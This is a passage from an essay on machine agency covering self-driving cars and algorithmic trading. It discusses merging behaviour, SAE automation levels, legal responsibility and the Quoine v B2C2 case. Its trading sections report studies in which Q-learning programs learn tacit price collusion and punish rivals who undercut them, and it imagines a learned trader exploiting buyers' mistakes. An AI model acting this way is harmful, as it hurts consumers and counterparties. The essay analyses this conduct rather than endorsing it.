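The companies' own accounts suggest that deployed systems mix these designs. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through the end of June 2026. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its system as neither purely a pipeline nor purely end-to-end. One part of a large network combines the camera, laser and radar readings. Another part, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. A third part uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car.

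Engineers can train these parts together, using errors in the proposed path to correct perception as well. But the network still produces an explicit list of objects, which other programs can check. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that a separate program in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks those that risk a collision. If the network proposes overtaking the cyclist and the checking program blocks it, the car stays behind. Because neither program alone determines what the car does, there is good reason to ask whether the whole car is an agent.

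The training also combines different methods. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides by Vanhoucke, describes networks that first copy expert drivers and then learn from preferences between different ways of driving, much as developers train chatbots. Waymo also trains its driving software by reinforcement learning in simulation, where a separate model called the Critic evaluates the driving.

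Other companies, including Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, rely more on a single network, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The article quotes a Waymo vice president as saying that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet Waymo's safety bar. It also points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

Waymo's account raises a difficulty for the instrumental view. Its best driving network is too big to run in a car, so engineers train a smaller network to reproduce what the large one does. If the rewards shaped only the large network, the small one is a supervised copy, like the network that learned to play Atari from DQN's moves. If the small network was also trained with rewards, it might be an agent. Waymo doesn't specify which network the rewards shape. It would be strange if that detail determined whether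 a taxi acts when it changes lanes, since the passenger could never notice the difference.

### Edging into a gap

The three designs can produce the same manoeuvre for different reasons. Suppose a car's lane is about to end and traffic in the next lane is dense. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) explains that there may be no gap large enough, so the car has to get another driver to make room. That driver may yield or keep going.

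Suppose that waiting for a large gap costs 12 seconds. Edging forward costs 2 seconds if the other driver yields, but 27 if she doesn't, because the car then has to brake and start again from a standstill. If p is the probability that she yields, the average cost of edging forward is

2p + 27(1 − p) = 27 − 25p

Edging forward is better if p is above 0.6. At 0.8 it costs 7 seconds on average, and at 0.1 it costs 24.5.

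A planner can do this calculation explicitly. *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data* (2021) estimates p with a small classifier trained on real traffic and uses it to predict what the other cars will do. The planner chooses actions by their expected reward, with a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision. It edges forward because it has computed that the other driver will probably make room.

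An imitator edges forward because people did so in similar situations. It may have no estimate of p, and it may have copied the move without the reason for it. If the human drivers edged forward only after someone waved them in, and the recordings don't show the wave, the imitator can learn to edge forward when no one has waved it in. Ortega and colleagues' model made the same kind of mistake with the prize and the frog.

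In self-play, vehicles learn the manoeuvre without being given demonstrations or an estimate of p. A vehicle that moves into a gap reaches its destination sooner, so training makes the move more likely, while the vehicle behind learns to make room because collisions are penalised. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tracked this process at a simulated obstruction that forced several highway lanes into one. They measured training in state transitions, each being one step by one vehicle.

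| Transitions in training | Behaviour at the obstruction |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Vehicles leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | They avoid collisions but can't merge across several lanes |
| 5 billion | Merging appears, but vehicles in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | Vehicles in the leftmost lane sometimes succeed |
| 100 billion | All vehicles get through reliably |

PlusAI (2026), a company that develops self-driving software, similarly claims that yielding and waiting for a clearer gap emerge from self-play without anyone programming them. These behaviours emerge only if the simulated traffic reacts to the learning car. Waymo compares training with replayed recordings to stepping into a video, because the surrounding cars ignore what the learner does. In such a simulation, edging forward would never make another car yield, so the learner could not discover through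 reward that it works.

### If other drivers stopped yielding

Human drivers might stop making room for robot taxis if they learned that the taxis always brake. *Automated cars meet human drivers* (Nyholm and Smids, 2020) discusses how people and automated cars can coordinate when they form expectations about each other in different ways. If drivers stopped yielding, p in the example might fall from 0.8 to 0.1, and a car that edged forward only because doing so worked should start to wait.

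A planner would stop edging forward as soon as its estimate of the probability that the other driver will yield fell. In a simulation in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019), a planner merged ahead of a cautious driver but, without retraining, merged behind an aggressive one because it predicted that driver would probably not yield. But if the estimate comes from a fixed classifier, and drivers who look as if they will yield no longer do, the planner will keep edging forward until engineers refit the classifier to recent traffic, though they wouldn't have to change the planner's search.

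A network trained to imitate recordings of human drivers would keep edging forward, and would brake when the gap closed if people did that in its training data. Retraining it on the old recordings wouldn't change this. It would need new recordings of people who have stopped edging forward, so human drivers would first have to discover that edging forward no longer works.

The self-play network would also brake if it detected the gap closing. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that it turned left across traffic when an oncoming car yielded, and waited otherwise. But it has no memory, so after ten drivers refused to make room, it would approach the eleventh the same way as the first. A network with memory, such as the one that learned to find the best slot machine, could in principle learn from the refusals.

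Retraining the self-play network requires no human examples, but repeating the same training wouldn't help, because the simulated drivers would again learn to yield to each other. Engineers would have to put less cooperative drivers into the simulation, perhaps by changing their rewards. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city by self-play on that city's map, but a map doesn't show whether local drivers let other cars in. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate with people, so it anchors them to a model of human driving.

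A planner that updates its estimate is an agent by itself under the causal test, at least with respect to merging. The self-play network adapts only together with its training process. For the imitator, the people who supply the demonstrations do the adapting.

### Who chooses the goals

The passenger chooses a self-driving car's destination, and its manufacturer decides what counts as driving well. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), one setting determines how much the car avoids inconveniencing others. A "selfish" car accelerates into a small gap and makes the human driver brake, while a "courteous" car slows down and merges behind her. The Gigaflow network has similar settings. Lowering the one for red lights makes the network more likely to run them, without retraining.

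This may seem to show that the car has no goals of its own, but the courier who delivers a parcel to someone else's address is still acting. It does show that the car has little autonomy in the sense of governing itself, and engineers have their own reasons to avoid the word. J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International (2021), sorts driving systems into levels by how they divide the work with people:

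- At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but a person has to watch the road.
- At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person has to take over when it asks.
- At Level 4, the system also deals with its own failures, within limits such as a certain city or certain weather.
- At Level 5, it can do this wherever a typically skilled person could drive.

At every level of automation, the driving task excludes choosing the destination and deciding when to travel. In its standard, SAE International rejects the term "autonomous" partly because roboticists first used it for systems that can make decisions independently, but people later applied it to any automated system. The broader use hides whether a car depends on outside information, in which case SAE would call it cooperative. SAE also notes that autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced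 driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands.

A high level on this scale is not evidence of agency. Airport shuttles that follow a fixed, enclosed course have been at Level 4 for decades. A system that drives through dense city traffic is only at Level 2 if its manufacturer requires a person to supervise it. According to SAE International, no set of tests can establish a system's level, because the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do. A test car can therefore be at Level 4 even while it has a supervisor on board.

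### Acting under human authority

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), Nyholm argues that self-driving cars have a fairly sophisticated form of agency but don't act on their own. People start, supervise and manage what the cars do, so he describes the cars as collaborators under human authority.

He distinguishes several kinds of agency by what a system can do. A system has basic agency if it pursues goals based on representations of the world, as does a robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. Principled agency also requires following rules about how to pursue the goal, and supervised agency adds an authority that can stop the agent or take over. Responsible agency requires being able to understand criticism and to defend or change one's conduct. A self-driving car that obeys traffic laws and can be stopped by its operator fits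 the description of supervised agency, but it can't defend its decision to edge into a gap.

Nyholm discusses two crashes from 2016. After one of Google's cars hit a bus, Google accepted some responsibility. After a fatal crash in a Tesla on "autopilot", Tesla said the customer was always in control and responsible. Both companies promised to improve their systems. These promises support Nyholm's claim that people manage these cars even when nobody is steering.

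One objection is that this sense of collaboration is too loose. The philosopher Köhler argues that current systems may have supervised agency without the capacities needed to collaborate, and that people use them as instruments. The objection is plausible for a self-driving taxi whose passenger is asleep. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs each keep track of what the other is trying to do, and nothing comparable happens between the passenger and the taxi. On Köhler's view, an instrument can still be an agent, as a sheepdog is when a shepherd uses it to move a flock.

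Another objection is that human authority is remote at Level 4, where no user has to watch the road. Nyholm can reply that the company exercises its authority beforehand, through testing, and afterwards, through updates. But no person decides whether the car edges into a given gap in traffic. Nyholm quotes a US military advisory board, which wrote in a report that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. The comparison supports his claim about authority, but it also shows that a machine could work under authority and still make its own decisions, as soldiers do.

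### The driver in law

Someone has to be legally responsible for how a car drives. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person who is in an authorised self-driving car and could take control, but isn't controlling it, is the "user-in-charge". With some exceptions, that person is not liable for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on, but is otherwise liable as the driver. *Automated Vehicles Act*, a guide by the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that an "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer, is responsible for the driving. Some cars will have no user-in-charge, and their operators will need a licence. Carrilho reports that the government aims to implement the Act fully in 2027.

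Legal responsibility for the driving doesn't depend on whether the car is an agent. If a manufacturer replaced a self-play network with hand-written rules and the new version met the same safety standard, the same company would be responsible, although Butlin would no longer count the car as an agent. A company could also sell one network both as a self-driving feature and as a driving aid that a person must supervise. After a crash, the law might hold the company responsible in the first case and the person in the second, even if the network had done the same thing in both.

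## Trading systems

"Trading algorithm" can mean a program that forecasts prices, one that sends orders according to a fixed rule, or one that has learned from rewards how to trade. Most tests of agency distinguish between the three, even when they are used on the same shares.

### A forecaster, a rule and a learned trader

Engineers train a price forecaster by supervised learning on past prices. It might take in a share's prices for the last month and output 101 as its estimate of tomorrow's price. A person reads the estimate and decides whether to buy.

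A rule trader is the same forecaster combined with a fixed rule, such as buying 100 shares whenever the forecast is at least 1 per cent above the current price and selling 100 whenever it is at least 1 per cent below.

A learned trader is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Its task might be execution, which means buying or selling a given number of shares within a given time at a good price. When selling, it observes how many shares and how much time are left, chooses how many shares to sell now, and receives the proceeds as its reward. Its task might instead be market making, which means offering both to buy and to sell, perhaps at 99.95 and 100.05, and earning the difference of 0.10 when it finds a customer on each side. If only sellers turn up, it accumulates shares that may lose value. It may then do better to lower both prices and earn less on each share in order to get rid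 of them.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal quoted a 2009 description of algorithmic trading, in which traders' computers place orders "without immediate human intervention". That description covers both programs that follow hand-written rules and programs that learned to trade, but not programs that only make forecasts for a person who places the orders. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, distinguish traditional algorithmic trading, which follows rules that people wrote, from "AI-powered trading", which uses reinforcement learning.

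The forecaster's estimates have little effect on later prices unless many people act on them, as in performative prediction. The rule trader is in a closed loop because its orders move the price it observes next. Suppose its forecaster has learned that sharp falls tend to continue. The rule trader sells, the sale pushes the price down, the forecaster predicts a further fall, and the rule trader sells again. The rule trader's outputs affect what it senses later, as Franklin and Graesser require of an agent, but neither its forecaster nor its rule accounts for this effect.

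### How a sale affects the next sale

Suppose a seller has 1,000 shares, the price is 100, and each share sold in a period lowers the price in that period by 0.01. For simplicity, all shares sold in a period fetch that period's final price. Selling everything at once lowers the price to 90 and brings in 90,000.

The seller could instead sell 500 shares in each of two periods. The first sale lowers the price to 95 and brings in 47,500. If the price then recovers half of that fall, the second period starts at 97.50, and the second sale lowers the price to 92.50 and brings in 46,250. The total is 93,750, which is 3,750 more than from selling everything at once.

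A program that considered only immediate rewards would sell everything at once, for a reward of 90,000, rather than sell 500 first for 47,500. A Q-learner that gives later rewards full weight would learn to value the first sale of 500 at 47,500 + 46,250 = 93,750. Selling less now is worthwhile only because of what it makes possible later, so a trader that learns to sell less in this way passes Butlin's test.

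The lasting part of the price fall also reduces what the second sale brings in. Without it, the second sale would bring in 47,500, like the first, for a total of 95,000. Suppose a large investor offers 94,500 for all the shares. A seller who ignores the first sale's effect on the second will expect 95,000 and refuse, but the two sales will bring in only 93,750, which is 750 less than the offer.

A forecaster trained on past prices does not learn how the seller's own sales affect the price. Those prices come from days when the seller was not selling these shares, and the forecaster's inputs do not include the planned sale. If the price usually stays near 100, the forecast for the next period is 100 whether the seller is about to sell no shares or all of them. The forecaster may have learned from other people's sales that the price tends to recover half of a sudden fall. If so, it could correctly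 predict 97.50 after the seller has sold 500 shares, but the seller needed that prediction before deciding how many to sell.

Adding the firm's own past orders to the data might not be enough. If the firm mostly sold when its staff expected bad news, the records mix the effect of selling with the effect of the news. Ortega and colleagues illustrated this problem with the expert who knew where the prize was. The firm could separate the two effects by selling random amounts on random days, although the experiment would cost money. If a search program then used the measured effect to plan sales, the combination would resemble R-Max, which Butlin counts as an agent. If a programmer instead typed in 0.01 as the effect, the system would be a planner of the kind Butlin excludes.

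### Learning to execute orders

Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns applied reinforcement learning to trade execution as early as 2006. According to Dou and colleagues, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and hedge funds often train execution programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. Training in a real market is slow and expensive because the program has to make bad trades to learn which ones to avoid.

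A simulated market has to respond to the program's orders. If it only replays recorded prices, selling all 1,000 shares at once will seem to bring in 100,000, and the program will learn to do that. Replayed traffic recordings have the same drawback for a car that is learning to drive.

To apply the causal test, suppose other traders learn to recognise the first sale of 500 and sell ahead of the second, so that the second period starts at 88. The second sale then lowers the price to 83 and brings in 41,500, for a total of 89,000, which is less than selling everything at once would bring in. Retraining against these rivals would produce a trader that sells everything at once. A frozen policy without memory would keep splitting the order, while one that remembered its earlier sales might learn from the losses.

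| System | Its orders affect its inputs | Instrumental view | Causal test | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster that advises a person | Only through other people's trades | No | No | It estimates prices |
| Forecaster with a fixed rule | Yes | No | No | It follows the rule |
| Learned trader, frozen after training | Yes | Yes, if training counted later rewards | Only for changes it can detect | It is trying to sell for as much as possible |

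On the instrumental view, a system that learns from rewards isn't always an agent. Dou and colleagues mention studies of market-making programs that have no record of the market's state and only learn which quote pays best on average. These are bandit programs that choose among quotes instead of levers, and Butlin generally doesn't count bandit programs as agents.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

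When several learners share a market, each one's rewards depend on what the others do. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms that sell similar products and use Q-learning programs to set prices. Each program observes both firms' last prices and receives its own firm's profit as the reward. The programs start with no information about demand and cannot communicate with each other.

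*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives the figures for a market with two firms, in which each unit costs 1 to make. At the competitive price of 1.473, neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, and each earns 0.223 per period. Their joint profit would be highest if both charged 1.925, when each would earn 0.338. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting of the programs. Average profits ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the joint maximum.

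Programs can arrive at high prices without having learned to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier study in which programs without memory or concern for the future kept output even lower than far-sighted programs did, which raises prices. A program with no memory can't punish a rival for undercutting it, so those programs had probably failed to find the best strategy. Calvano and colleagues therefore count high prices as cooperation only when the programs use rewards and punishments that make undercutting unprofitable.

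After training two pricing programs, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single period to see whether the other would punish it. The other lowered its price in response, and both prices usually returned to their earlier level after five to seven periods. The researchers interpret this as punishment followed by renewed cooperation.

Den Boer and colleagues reply that strategies without any such scheme can produce the same pattern. In a simpler version with only two possible prices, they found that the programs did not consistently learn to collude and that many of the high prices came from strategies that did not punish undercutting. They also cite other researchers' finding that prices became competitive when the programs took into account what their other possible prices would have earned. High prices may therefore be a sign of poor learning rather than good planning.

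Another problem is that the programs took at least 400,000 periods to settle, which would be almost 1,100 years if a shop changed its prices once a day. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale remains an open issue, but note that prices start to rise much earlier.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Traders can also profit by restraining themselves. Suppose two traders know that an asset priced at 100 is worth 110, and each share either of them buys raises the price by 0.01. The table shows what they earn if both pay the final price.

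| Trader A buys | Trader B buys | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 333 | 106.67 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| 250 | 250 | 105.00 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 375 | 250 | 106.25 | 1,406 | 938 |

In the competitive outcome, each trader buys about 333 shares. Both do better if each buys 250, but A can then gain another 156 by buying 375 while the other trader still buys 250. If both then went back to 333 shares for the next two periods, A would make 139 less in each period than if both had kept buying 250, so it would lose more than it had gained.

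Dou and colleagues tested whether Q-learning traders would reach such an arrangement. In each period of their simulated market, two programs receive the value of a new asset, along with the previous asset's value and price. A market maker sets the price after it is given the combined total of their orders and some random ones. The programs discount profits by a factor of 0.95 per period. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 simulations, which ran until the strategies had stayed the same for a million periods.

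When there were few random orders, the previous price showed fairly reliably whether the other program had bought or sold a lot. The programs' profits were then on average about 75 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the joint maximum, or about 10 per cent above the competitive level. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively for one period, it gained and the other lost. In the next period, both traded aggressively and were worse off than usual. When the researchers stopped the programs from observing the previous price, the extra profit fell to zero.

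With many random orders, the traders' profits were still above the competitive level, but when one program traded aggressively, the other did not respond. Dou and colleagues explain this by a bias in learning. Suppose aggressive trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading 9, the program's estimates are correct at first, and the learning rate is 0.5. An unlucky loss of 10 on one aggressive trade lowers the estimate for aggressive trading from 10 to 0, so the program switches to cautious trading and seldom corrects the estimate. A lucky profit of 30 raises the estimate to 20, but the program keeps trading aggressively and later results correct it. Random orders affect large trades most, so both programs tend to make the error of abandoning aggressive trading, and both earn more as a result.

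Dou and colleagues call these two routes to high profits "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". The experiments show that both are possible but don't establish how common they are in real markets. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade per second, that would take between eight months and almost 1,600 years. Real traders also join and leave markets. Den Boer and colleagues cite a study in which collusion between pricing programs broke down when they moved from their training environment to the market.

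### Does coordination show agency?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues say the programs have no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the word's ordinary meaning, but whether the programs colluded in that sense does not settle whether they acted toward goals.

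Coordination alone is weak evidence of agency. A programmer could write a trading program that buys 333 shares if the last price was too high and 250 otherwise. Two copies would coordinate just as well without having learned anything. In the noisy market, two programs can appear to coordinate even when neither reacts to the other. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learner similarly cooperated with its own earlier moves because its estimates of their effects were wrong.

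Better evidence comes from changing what the programs know and how much they value future profits. In the market with few random orders, the programs' restraint depended on seeing the last price and increased when future profits had more weight, as one would expect if they held back because of what would happen next. In the noisy market, the weight on future profits made little difference, so those programs were probably not holding back for the sake of later profits.

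An observer who saw only the profits might say that in both cases the traders want to keep the price favourable, and would then wrongly expect punishment in the noisy market. On the instrumental view, all these Q-learners may still be agents, because their training promotes profit over many periods. But in the noisy market, their restraint is a mistake in pursuing profit rather than a means to it. In both cases, each program's only goal is its own profit, so the experiments provide no evidence that the two traders together form a further agent.

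### Where the trading system ends

A learned trading model seldom sends its orders straight to an exchange. If it proposes selling 500 shares, for example, a risk limit might reduce the order to 300, and an order router would then divide the 300 among three exchanges according to their current prices. A person on the trading desk can stop the sales, and the firm decides every month which version of the model to use.

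The risk limit and the router can be simple rules, no more like agents than a thermostat. To predict the next order, an observer has to consider them together with the policy, because the policy alone would suggest 500. To predict what will happen next month if rivals begin to sell ahead of the orders, the observer also has to include the desk. The frozen policy may keep splitting its sales while the staff notice the losses and retrain or replace it. In that case the firm as a whole passes the causal test, as Kenton and colleagues' umbrella seller did. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on the frame, but the purpose of the prediction gives a reason to choose one.

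How the firm chooses between versions can also affect whether the trader counts as an agent under the instrumental view, as it did for Krueger and colleagues' recommenders. If the firm runs twenty versions of the rule trader in the real market and keeps the most profitable, it may favour one whose orders move prices to the firm's advantage. If it compares the versions on recorded prices, it cannot select for such effects.

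### The programmer's state of mind

In 2020, the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a trading program's owner knew when the program made a contract by itself. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform and was also its main market maker. B2C2, another market maker, used a program designed almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The program calculated its prices from the best orders on the platform. Boonen had added a "deep price" of 10 bitcoins for one ether for the program to use if there were no suitable orders.

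In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own market-making program, which could then no longer get prices from other exchanges. Soon few orders were left on the platform. The platform's software automatically flagged two customers who had borrowed ether and might be unable to repay it, and bought ether for them at the best available price. B2C2's program was offering ether at about 10 bitcoins, roughly 250 times the market rate of 0.04. In 13 trades, it sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

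Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about or should have known about. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority held that it was the programmer's if the program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. The court therefore considered whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his deep price, and had set it to take advantage of this. It found that he had set the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. It concluded that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades, but rejected a separate claim for breach of trust.

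This approach treats the program's output as the result of a decision Boonen made in advance. That suits B2C2's program, which was not an agent on the instrumental view because it had learned nothing. It suits a learned trader less well. Suppose a market-making policy had often met forced buyers in a simulated market and learned from its rewards to ask for 10 bitcoins whenever other orders disappeared. Nobody would have chosen that price, so asking about the programmer's reasons would reveal little except that she wanted a profitable trader.

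Being deterministic is different from being unable to develop new responses, although *Quoine* links the two. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* contrasts deterministic programs with machine-learned ones whose output may vary for the same input. But a frozen neural network can always give the same output for the same input, even though no programmer chose any of its responses. A hand-written program that picks one of two prices at random is not deterministic, but its programmer knows both prices. For the question about knowledge, it matters more whether a person foresaw the response than whether the program is deterministic.

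Showing that the learned trader is an agent would not help much either. Quoine's defence depended on what someone knew about the buyers' mistake, and minimal agency requires a goal rather than such knowledge. On the instrumental view, the trader could ask for 10 bitcoins because doing so had led to profit, without representing the buyer as mistaken.

Part of the court's approach could still apply. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the trial court considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the software, while the appeal court extended the period until the contract was made. The appeal court also included the knowledge of whoever was running the program. If a firm's staff saw in tests that their learned trader exploited forced buyers, and left it running to profit from the buyers' mistakes, a court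 could rely on what the staff knew. If nobody had looked, the court might have to ask whether a reasonable firm would have tested the trader with an empty order book.
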